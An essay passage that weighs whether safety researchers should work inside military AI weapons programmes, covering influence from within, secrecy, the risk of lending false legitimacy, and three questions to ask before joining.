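Some safety researchers would rather influence weapons from within. Test results, failures and draft rules are often secret, so outsiders may never see important decisions. Scharre and Horowitz shaped the Directive from inside the Pentagon, and no outside critic has influenced the American rules as much. An engineer on a drone programme could notice that many of the test pictures were nearly identical and insist on a better test before anyone approved the drone.

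If careful people stay away, the programme may hire less careful ones. A researcher who understands both neural networks and safety cases is harder to replace than a supplier of general-purpose models, so she may have more bargaining power than a large company.

But her presence can make a weapon look safer than it is, and secrecy rules may stop her from correcting that impression. Her employer can also ignore her. Anthropic was already working inside the Pentagon's classified networks when it offered to help make its models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not take up the offer.

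Before joining a weapons programme, a researcher could ask whether she may report a bad result to someone outside it, whether that person can delay the weapon, and whether she would keep the right to describe her concerns to Congress if she resigned. If all three answers are no, she can still improve the weapon, but she will have little say in how the military uses it.
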